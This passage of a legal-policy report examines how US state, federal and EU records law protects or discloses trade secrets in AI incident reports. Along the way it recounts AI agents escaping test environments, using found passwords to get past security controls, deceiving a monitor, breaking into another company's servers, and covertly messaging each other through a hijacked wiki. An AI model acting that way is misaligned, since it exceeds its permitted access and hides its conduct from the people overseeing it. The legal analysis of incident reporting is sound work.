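The act exempts documents from disclosure but doesn't make the facts in them secret. A developer can publish its own account, and a company whose server an AI agent entered can publish what it found. The exemption alone doesn't stop the state from warning people in its own words. Officials might know little, though, because a separate provision restricts reports "related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. That provision appears alongside the rules for risk assessments, so it may not apply to incident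 reports, but its wording is broad enough to cover an agent's escape during internal testing.

### Incidents that fall outside the exemption

A report is exempt only if it concerns a critical safety incident and is submitted to the Office of Emergency Services under the act. The invented incident probably doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident. The agent copied files and caused a two-day shutdown, but nobody was hurt, and nothing in the report shows that it deceived its developer. California officials similarly found that the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold.

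If the developer reported the hypothetical incident anyway, its account might not be exempt under SB 53. The state would then have to apply the general rules of the Public Records Act. These protect trade secrets through a privilege in the state's evidence law, which does not apply if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The state can withhold other information only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A developer may therefore have to defend its secrets when it volunteers a report of a minor incident, even though it would not have to when reporting a catastrophe.

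The most urgent reports may also fall outside the exemption. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report sent only to the police does not go to the Office of Emergency Services, so the exemption doesn't cover it. The police may still be able to withhold it under separate rules for investigation files.

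### When California passes a report on

The state's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. When doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

The provision requires officials to consider trade secrets but doesn't forbid them to share reports that contain trade secrets. The act doesn't require officials to warn the developer first or hear its objections. It also doesn't require the developer to identify its secrets, though doing so would be wise because officials can't weigh a risk they don't recognise. The provision doesn't list other AI developers as recipients, so it gives the state no express power to send them the report, even if their systems have the same weakness.

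Once a federal agency receives a report from California, anyone can request it under FOIA. California's exemption does not bind the agency, because Exemption 3 covers secrecy required by federal statutes, not state ones. Exemption 4 could still apply, since a state government counts as a "person" from whom an agency can obtain information. A developer could therefore need a trade secret claim to keep the federal agency from releasing the report, even if it needed none in California.

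SB 53 may also let developers avoid filing in California. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. A developer that declares this and then doesn't follow the standard violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose it.

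The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. If a developer switched to a federal standard that required reports to a federal agency, FOIA would govern requests for those reports. The developer would lose California's exemption for whole reports unless a federal statute provided a similar exemption.

### The yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from disclosing.

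Of these limits, anonymity may remove more information than trade secrecy does. Few companies train frontier models, and fewer will have a reportable incident in a given year. If the office wrote that an unreleased coding agent had deceived its monitor in March, many readers could guess whose agent it was. The office might therefore have to leave out the month and the type of model, even though neither is a trade secret in the ordinary sense.

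The quality of the summary also depends on what the office collects. From the required answers alone, the office could count incidents and report how many involved internal use. It could not calculate how long developers took to notice them, because the form has to include the date of an incident but not the date of its discovery. The office can add questions to the form, and giving the date of discovery would reveal little commercially sensitive information.

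The act sets no procedure for deciding what counts as a trade secret in the summary. A developer doesn't have to submit evidence for a trade secret claim, and the office doesn't have to explain what it removed. Because the summary combines many incidents, readers may not notice that anything is missing.

### Redacting the documents developers publish

California has a separate rule for documents that developers must publish themselves. Large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must post a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact either document where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

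A developer that redacts such a document must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is trying to protect. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

For example, a developer might remove the alert thresholds from its framework and write, "We have removed numerical settings for our monitoring system because attackers could use them to avoid detection." Readers would learn more from this than from the labels in NHTSA's crash data, because they would know what was missing and that the reason was security, not competition.

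No official has to approve the redactions in advance, and the developer doesn't automatically send the state an unredacted copy. The duty to keep the original matters mainly if the attorney general, who enforces the act, later investigates. A court could then compare the redacted text with the developer's stated reason for redacting it.

A developer in California therefore has to justify removing even one sentence from its published framework, while an entire incident report can stay secret without any justification from the developer.

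### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially gave officials much better access to unredacted documents than California does. The version that the Legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions". Developers could remove trade secrets, details that would endanger public safety, private information about employees or customers, and information that the law kept confidential. However, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, so developers could not hide trade secrets from them.

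Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the Legislature. The amendments were modeled on California's SB 53 and brought the act much closer to it, so New York's rules for redacting published documents are likely to resemble California's. How much of an incident report stays secret depends instead on whether the whole report is exempt from disclosure or only part of it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and must issue annual reports.

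If no special exemption applies, New York's Freedom of Information Law governs disclosure. It protects trade secrets, as well as other company information if releasing it would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the business. This injury test resembles the federal one that the Supreme Court abolished in *Argus Leader*. In *Verizon New York v. Public Service Commission* (2016), a New York appeals court held that a company does not have to prove such injury for a genuine trade secret, but must do so for other commercial information.

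A company can ask for protection when it submits the information, but it must give its reasons in writing. If someone later requests the record, the agency notifies the company and lets it explain why secrecy is necessary. The company must prove that its information qualifies for protection.

Under these rules, the developer in the invented example could probably protect its scoring formula as a trade secret. To protect its account of what its monitor missed, it might have to show how a rival would use that account to cause it substantial harm. It would have little chance of protecting the dates. A report written within 72 hours may not contain much technical detail, so the most important disputes would probably be about what the developer sends later.

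If SB 315, the Illinois reporting law, doesn't exempt incident reports from public disclosure, the state's general records law applies. That law protects trade secrets and commercial information if the company claimed confidentiality when it supplied them and disclosure would cause competitive harm. The claim covers only the records it directly applies to. A developer relying on this law would have to mark the sensitive parts before anyone asked for them, because an unmarked report might not qualify.

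When a developer reports the same incident in several states, the least protective law could matter most. If it files in California and New York, and New York releases the date and a description, the public can read those details even though California withholds them. An exemption for whole reports keeps information from the public only if no other government that holds the same information has to release it.

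### The White House demand and the voluntary practices

The federal government began demanding incident disclosures before it had decided how to treat them. On 9 October 2026, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that disclosure was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It did not specify penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

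On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications. The next day it published a report on several incidents without naming the affected systems. A State Department official gave details missing from Anthropic's account: 19 of the applications dated from August and one from May, the department had processed none of them, and none of its systems had been compromised. As the affected party, the department could describe the incident on its own website without publishing Anthropic's report.

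Aydogan's account of the demand mentions no promise to keep reports confidential and no plan to publish them. Under the Justice Department's reading of *Argus Leader*, the absence of both favours keeping the reports secret. The force could therefore collect many reports, most of them secret, even if it never decides to keep them secret.

Whether the public can get the reports through FOIA also depends on who receives them. FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House units whose only function is to advise and assist the president. If the force is such a unit and keeps the reports to itself, a requester may be unable to get them through FOIA. Copies sent to the State Department or the Commerce Department would be subject to FOIA because both are federal agencies.

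*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), which the trade publication ISSSource ran ten days after the demand, covers the new federal guide from NIST, NSA and CISA that defines a control incident. The last two of the guide's ten practices are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The guide also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Its definitions cover far more than California's four kinds of critical safety incident, because a control incident doesn't have to injure anyone or even affect an outside party.

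A voluntary guide can't exempt a report from FOIA, because only Congress can create an exemption. At most, it could include an assurance of privacy that would help a developer meet the *Argus Leader* test. NSA (2026), the release urging organisations to adopt the practices, gives no such assurance. The agencies list public sharing as a separate practice, which signals that they want some information to reach the public. But encouraging a developer to publish its own account doesn't tell it that the government will publish the report it files.

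The agencies may still develop clearer confidentiality terms. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and listed incident information sharing among the subjects for further work. If NIST wants developers to send it detailed reports, it could state in advance which details it will keep confidential.

### Federal statutes that could make a report secret

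FOIA Exemption 3 could protect an AI incident report without any trade secret claim. It applies if another federal statute requires an agency to withhold the information or sets specific criteria for withholding it. A statute that Congress passed after October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. The agency doesn't have to show that disclosure would harm the company's business, because the foreseeable-harm requirement doesn't apply to this exemption. Three existing statutes might cover some AI incidents, but Congress wrote all of them for attacks on computers or infrastructure.

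**The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** requires the government to withhold from FOIA requesters the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with it for cybersecurity purposes. State records laws can't force their release either. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability.

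A stopgap keeps the act's protections in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. In October, Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. If the act expires, it will still protect information that companies shared under it before then, but new reports will need another basis for secrecy.

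Parts of the invented report fit the act quite well. Field 3 describes how the agent found and used a password, and field 4 describes the resulting harm. The gap in field 6 could count as a vulnerability, because it let the agent avoid a security control. Closing the route in field 8 looks like a defensive measure. The training tasks and scoring formula in field 7 are harder to fit, because they explain why the agent behaved that way, not how anyone could attack a computer. The developer could argue that a training process that teaches agents to bypass controls is itself a vulnerability, but that would be a very broad reading of the term.

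**The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002** has no expiry date. It protects information about threats to critical infrastructure from public disclosure when companies voluntarily submit it to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency CISA. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their failure would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. The company must state in writing that it expects protection under the act. The protection applies even if the information isn't a trade secret, and an official who discloses protected information without permission can face criminal penalties.

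A developer could use this act if its agent had entered a power company's network, but a report on a break-in at an ordinary software company may not qualify. A report sent only to the State Department wouldn't qualify, because it went to the wrong agency. The act also requires the submission to be voluntary, which it is unless the receiving agency has used legal authority to compel it. The administration calls disclosure an obligation, but without a statute or penalty behind the White House demand, a developer could plausibly say that no agency had compelled its report.

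The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require some companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and it exempts these reports from FOIA and state records laws. Congress has enacted the statute, but the reporting duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule. In late September 2026, Poireault (2026), in *US*, described the act as likely to move forward soon but with important details uncertain. The act also protects voluntary reports, so a developer might try to use that protection before the duty begins.

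### Why an autonomous agent fits these laws badly

All three statutes are easiest to apply when a company reports an attack on itself. In a control incident, the developer may instead be reporting what its own system did to someone else. According to a footnote in the guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An incident can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

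The distinction causes the most trouble under the 2022 act, which covers incidents that a company experiences. The company whose server the agent entered clearly experienced one. The developer has a weaker argument that it did, unless the agent also compromised the developer's own systems as it left. The victim's report could therefore be protected while the developer's report of the same event is not.

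The 2015 act is more flexible. It defines a cybersecurity threat partly as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a computer system or its information. The act doesn't specify that a person must make the effort, so an agent's break-in to a server could count. Some of the act's examples require "malicious" activity, and a court might hesitate to call an agent malicious when it was trying to complete a task. But the act also covers vulnerabilities and methods of defeating controls, which don't depend on anyone's motive.

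Other control incidents involve no attack on a computer. Anthropic's model submitted its visa applications through a public web form, and another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The guide's other examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the misuse of physical machinery. A developer reporting such an incident would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to keep most of the details confidential, even if it sent the report to a cybersecurity agency.

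Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing an incident-reporting statute for AI. To exempt the reports from disclosure under FOIA, the statute would have to refer expressly to Exemption 3 and specify what agencies must withhold. It could exempt whole reports, as California does, or only certain fields. If it did neither, disclosure would depend on Exemption 4 and on what the agency had told developers before they filed.

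### The government's refusal to release its AI testing framework

The federal government has already combined several exemptions to keep AI records secret, as a pending lawsuit shows. The lawsuit concerns a voluntary framework for testing models before release, not incident reports. Leading AI companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in August 2026, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The identities of the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models were also secret.

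Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework and related records under FOIA on 7 August. On 1 September, it sued four federal bodies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*) and asked the court to order expedited disclosure (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Complaint*). Two weeks later, it narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which AI companies participate in Gold Eagle.

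Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. It could receive information from AI incidents, such as details of the Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents used. When the White House launched the clearinghouse in July, it did not explain how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

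The Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four defendants on 30 October. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said that it could not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's index of the withheld records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), cites these exemptions:

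| Records | Length | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. Exemption 5 protects some internal government communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 cybersecurity act. It said it withheld the messages because it had identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.

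The argument for Exemption 4 is fairly strong, because customer lists are ordinary commercial information even when an agency copies them into its own messages. The argument for Exemption 3 is less obvious, because a customer list doesn't describe a cyber threat, and a framework for testing models is not clearly a defensive measure that a company shared with the government. The records may contain details that explain the claim, but a court would need to know how those details fit the statute. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

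The government could use the same approach for incident reports. It could classify a report whose release would endanger national security and withhold it under Exemption 1, even if the developer never asked for secrecy. It could cite the 2015 act for the technical details of a break-in and Exemption 4 for the developer's commercial information. A requester who defeated the trade secret claim would still have to overcome the other two grounds for withholding.

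### The rules compared

The table separates incident reports from documents that developers publish themselves. The rows for New York and Illinois show each state's general records law, which applies unless another statute exempts the report.

| Jurisdiction and information | Whole-report exemption or itemised claim | Substantiation | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident reports | Whole report; no trade secret claim needed | None | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
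| California: documents developers must publish | Itemised redactions | Published description and justification, as far as secrecy allows; original kept for five years | The redacted document |
| New York: general records law | Itemised claim | Written reasons; company has the burden of proof | Non-exempt parts on request; the RAISE Act office also issues annual reports |
| Illinois: general records law | Itemised claim | Claim made when filing; disclosure must cause competitive harm | Non-exempt parts on request |
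| Federal: reports covered only by Exemption 4 | Itemised claim | Evidence that the company keeps the information private and that release would cause foreseeable harm | Non-exempt parts on request |
| Federal: information covered by the 2015 cybersecurity act | Covers threat indicators and defensive measures; no trade secret claim needed | Information must fit the act's definitions; no proof of commercial harm | None required |
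| Federal: classified information | Can cover a whole report; no trade secret claim needed | Government must justify classification | None required |

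## How does European Union law treat secrets in incident reports?

A developer that offers its models in Europe may also have to report an incident to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act requires the officials who receive the report to protect any trade secrets in it. But an older law lets people in the EU request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. Under that law, the public interest can outweigh a company's commercial interests. EU courts have not yet decided how the two laws apply together to AI incident reports.

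### Who has to report, and since when

The AI Act imposes two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to providers (the act's word for developers) of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable general models, and the act presumes a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

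Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These providers normally report to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale (DLA Piper, 2025).

| | Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Article 73: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
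| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| When the duty applies | Since 2 August 2025; models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 | In practice, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duty applies to almost nothing yet, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement did not affect Article 55. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3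 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The July amendment also redirects some Article 73 reports to the AI Office. A company that develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. This matters for secrecy because each country's records law governs requests to its national authority, while a single EU law governs requests to the Commission.

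A "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The invented incident doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding.

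### What the Code of Practice adds

Companies can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

The code also lists what a report should contain: the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response, and a root cause analysis that covers any failed safeguards. These items match almost every field of the invented report, including fields 6 to 8, which California's form doesn't have to include. Signatories may redact from their reports to the AI Office only what other EU law requires them to, so a developer can't leave out the cause just because a competitor would like to know it. The developer could still describe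 the scoring formula in words, since the code doesn't ask for formulas.

To encourage candour, signatories to the code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Hennis also notes that the code, unlike the act, mentions near misses. Developers must consider these when they reassess their risks but do not have to report them.

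Under the code, signatories publish summaries of their safety framework and of the report they write for each model, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not provide for public summaries of incident reports. The public could still learn of an incident indirectly, if it led a developer to update a model report and the published summary mentioned the incident.

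### Article 78 and the Trade Secrets Directive

Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs what the AI Office does with the contents of the reports it receives. The article binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the private organisations that certify some products) and everyone else involved in applying the act. They must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property, including source code. They must also protect investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Article 55 refers expressly to these duties, so they cover incident reports about general-purpose models.

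Other parts of the article allow officials to request only data that are strictly necessary for their task and require them to delete the data when they no longer need them. A requester who waits several years for an investigation to end may therefore find that part of the file has been deleted.

Article 78 has two relevant exceptions. First, it does not affect officials' power to exchange information and issue warnings. If the developer's monitor had a gap that other companies' monitors probably share, the Commission could warn those companies, though it would still have a reason under Article 78 to leave out the formula and thresholds. Second, the article does not protect trade secrets in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive.

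That directive, adopted in 2016, requires EU countries to let companies sue over stolen secrets. Its definition of a trade secret sets the same basic conditions as the American definitions. Article 5 tells courts to dismiss a claim against someone who disclosed a secret to exercise freedom of expression, to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, or to protect another legally recognised legitimate interest. These exceptions suit a journalist or an employee whom a company has sued. They are much less clear about what an official at the AI Office may do, because the AI Act adopts them without explaining how they apply to a regulator.

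Article 1 of the directive helps requesters more. It leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires or allows public authorities to disclose information they hold about businesses, and the preamble gives the EU's access-to-documents law as an example. A company therefore can't defeat a request just by showing that the information meets the directive's definition of a trade secret.

Critics think Article 78 favours companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a company can obstruct access simply by asserting that something is confidential. This criticism has some force, because Article 78 does not require a company to mark its secrets, justify them or say when they will expire, and it has no counterpart to the letter and certificate that NHTSA demands from carmakers. Oxford Law Blogs also argues that the article lets regulators disclose information only where "strictly necessary", but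 this is a misreading, since those words limit what authorities may request, not what they may disclose.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the arrangement more favourably, as sending sensitive information to a narrower audience under a duty of confidentiality. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the act's preamble, gives a similar reason, "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The arrangement works well for getting field 7 to a regulator, but it doesn't by itself help another developer with the same fault in its training.

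### How an outsider would ask for the report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right of access to documents held by the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission may also answer requests from anyone else. The right covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the right also covers incident reports that developers submit to the Office.

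A requester doesn't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, which it can extend once by another 15. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can criticise a refusal but not overturn it. The Commission must consult the company before it decides, unless the answer is obvious.

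The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". Public security is a separate ground for refusal, with no such override. If the invented developer had not yet repaired its monitor, the Commission could withhold the description of the gap on security grounds, even if the public interest in disclosure were strong. Whichever exception applies, the Commission must release the parts of the document that the exception does not cover.

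The law does not define commercial interests, and a company's wish for privacy is not enough to establish one. The Commission has to explain how disclosure could specifically and actually harm the interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. But the EU's courts let the Commission presume harm for some kinds of document.

### PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health

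On 22 January 2020, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided two appeals about whether such a presumption protects safety studies that companies submit to a regulator. Both were against the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the EU market and must follow Regulation 1049/2001.

PTC Therapeutics had submitted a clinical study report to obtain approval for Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another drug company asked the agency for the report. The agency decided to release most of it, after removing details such as batch numbers, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and PTC's discussions with the American regulator. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. In the other case, MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

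Both companies argued that the agency should have presumed that the entire reports were confidential. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, agreed, but the Court did not. It held that an institution may presume confidentiality but does not have to. An agency may always examine the document and decide passage by passage.

The companies also failed to show that disclosure would harm them. A company that wants protection must tell the agency, before the agency decides, which passages are sensitive and how their release would hurt the company. PTC argued in general terms that a competitor could use the report to support its own application. The Court found that this did not establish a foreseeable risk from any particular passage the agency planned to release.

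Tesla's general letters to NHTSA would probably have failed this test. The hypothetical developer could meet it for the scoring formula by explaining what the formula cost to develop and how a rival would use it. The developer would have more difficulty meeting it for the finding that staff took nine days to notice the agent's escape.

Despite these rulings, a company that expects to lose in court can still delay publication for years, possibly longer than the information remains useful to other AI developers. The agency decided in November 2015 to release PTC's report, but a judge suspended the release while the General Court heard the case.

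### Does this reasoning reach AI incident reports?

There is a good argument that the EU rules on public access to medicines data also apply to AI incident reports. Regulation 1049/2001 covers the Commission as well as the medicines agency, and both receive safety information that companies would prefer to keep from competitors. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. On this reading, Article 78 bars officials from leaking secrets or publishing them on their own initiative, while the access regulation governs what happens when someone requests them. Spina Alì and Yu, in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, have proposed borrowing the pharmaceutical sector's solutions for AI, though for certifying AI systems rather than for handling incident reports.

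The rulings are limited, however, because the Court said only that the medicines agency did not have to presume confidentiality, and did not forbid institutions from doing so. In those cases, the agency wanted to publish and the companies tried to stop it. If the AI Office wanted to keep an incident report secret, PTC would help the requester much less.

The AI Office could also point to competition law. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company that believed a cartel had overcharged it asked for the Commission's file on the cartel. The Court let the Commission presume that releasing the file would harm both the companies' commercial interests and the investigation. It relied on competition law's own restrictive rules on who may see the file and how officials may use the information. Article 78 looks similar, as do the rules that the July 2026 amendment added for AI systems the AI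 Office supervises. Those rules restrict the use of information to the purposes of the act and give a company under investigation access to the file, subject to the protection of other people's business secrets.

These parallels fit an investigation file better than an incident report. The Commission opens a cartel file because it suspects an offence, while a developer must report a serious incident even if the developer has broken no rule. The new file-access rules also concern AI systems, not the reports on general-purpose models that Article 55 requires. The amendment requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and the decision's main content, while taking account of confidential information.

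Another objection is that publication might make developers less candid. Drug companies have a strong reason to submit detailed studies, because they need permission to sell their products. AI developers lack that incentive when they report incidents. The objection has some merit for near misses and other events that nobody has to report. It is weaker for mandatory reports, because the Commission can fine a provider for giving it incomplete information.

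The Commission could probably refuse to release an incident report while it is investigating the incident. Once it closes the case, a refusal to release even the dates and a general account of the cause would be harder to defend. A requester could then cite the medicines rulings to show that a regulator can separate the sensitive passages from the rest.

### OpenAI's reports to the Commission

OpenAI's notification about the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. That became less true after Hugging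 Face published its own reconstruction and METR and Redwood Research read transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

None of this information came from the Commission's copy of the report. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI notified it, but press accounts of the notification quote company publications and official statements, not the report, and mention no request for it under Regulation 1049/2001. People outside the two organisations therefore don't know what OpenAI told the Commission about the cause, or whether it matches what the company told the public.

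It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption still applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it does. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One of the two models was already on sale, which supports their view, but the unreleased one did most of the damage. The Commission's duty of confidentiality applies either way, because Article 78 covers any information officials obtain in carrying out their tasks.

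Outsiders can't be sure which incidents OpenAI has reported. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German wiki and used about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to each other. In early September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about this but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had not reported the wiki incident. It also quoted the Commission as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in which researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library. A public list of incident reports would have settled the contradiction, but the AI Act does not require one.

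The public needs the filing date to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". If someone requested only the date, the Commission could hardly cite commercial interests to refuse, so it would probably have to cite the need to protect its investigation.

The AI Office now has an investigation to protect. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name the companies, and their answers are not public.

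### The same report in Brussels and in Washington

To withhold the same report, a US agency would have to show foreseeable commercial harm, at least under *Seife*. The Commission also has to justify a refusal, and in practice both depend on the company to explain the harm. But if the EU's courts extended the cartel presumption to incident reports, nobody would have to show that disclosing a particular report would cause harm, and the requester would have to prove that the presumption did not apply to it.

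Unlike a US court that follows *Seife*, the Commission has to weigh the public interest, and must release commercially sensitive information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the commercial interest in secrecy. Requesters seldom win on this ground, because the courts expect them to identify a specific need and not just the general value of transparency. EU law presumes that the public interest prevails for information about emissions into the environment, but it has no such presumption for AI.

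A developer whose agents use the same type of download server as OpenAI's could describe a specific need to know how to stop them from escaping. The Commission might answer that it could meet that need by warning developers, without releasing the report. That answer would be convincing only if the Commission had issued the warning.

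## How do chemical, medical and vehicle safety laws limit secrecy claims?

An EU official would have to weigh commercial harm against public need after receiving a report. Older American safety laws leave officials less to decide, because Congress or the regulator has usually settled in advance which facts a company may keep secret, and sometimes for how long.

### Safety studies of chemicals and pesticides

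The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. Section 14 of the act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep information confidential if it qualifies for FOIA Exemption 4 and the company has properly claimed confidentiality. That protection doesn't extend to health and safety studies of chemicals already on sale, or of chemicals that a company must test or notify EPA about. EPA can't cite Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for one of these studies.

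A company can't keep a toxicity study secret even if it proves that rivals would save money by reading it. It can protect only the parts that reveal how it makes or processes the chemical, or the proportions of a mixture.

A toxicity study is much less useful to readers who don't know which chemical it describes, and industry and environmental groups have argued for years about whether companies can keep the name secret. In 2010, EPA announced that it would generally not protect a chemical's identity in a safety study unless the name itself revealed a process or the make-up of a mixture, a policy quoted by EWG, the Environmental Working Group. An industry paper in the Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argues that Congress meant to protect secret identities even in these studies, and that EPA policy had done so for nearly 30 years. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, replied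 to a similar paper from the American Chemistry Council that the industry was replacing the statute's plain words with a balancing test. The text supports Earthjustice, since the current version of section 14, which Congress rewrote in 2016, mentions molecular structures but protects them only where they disclose a process or a proportion.

Industry lawyers also object because safety studies are expensive to produce. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) argue that access to these studies should reflect the intellectual property they contain.

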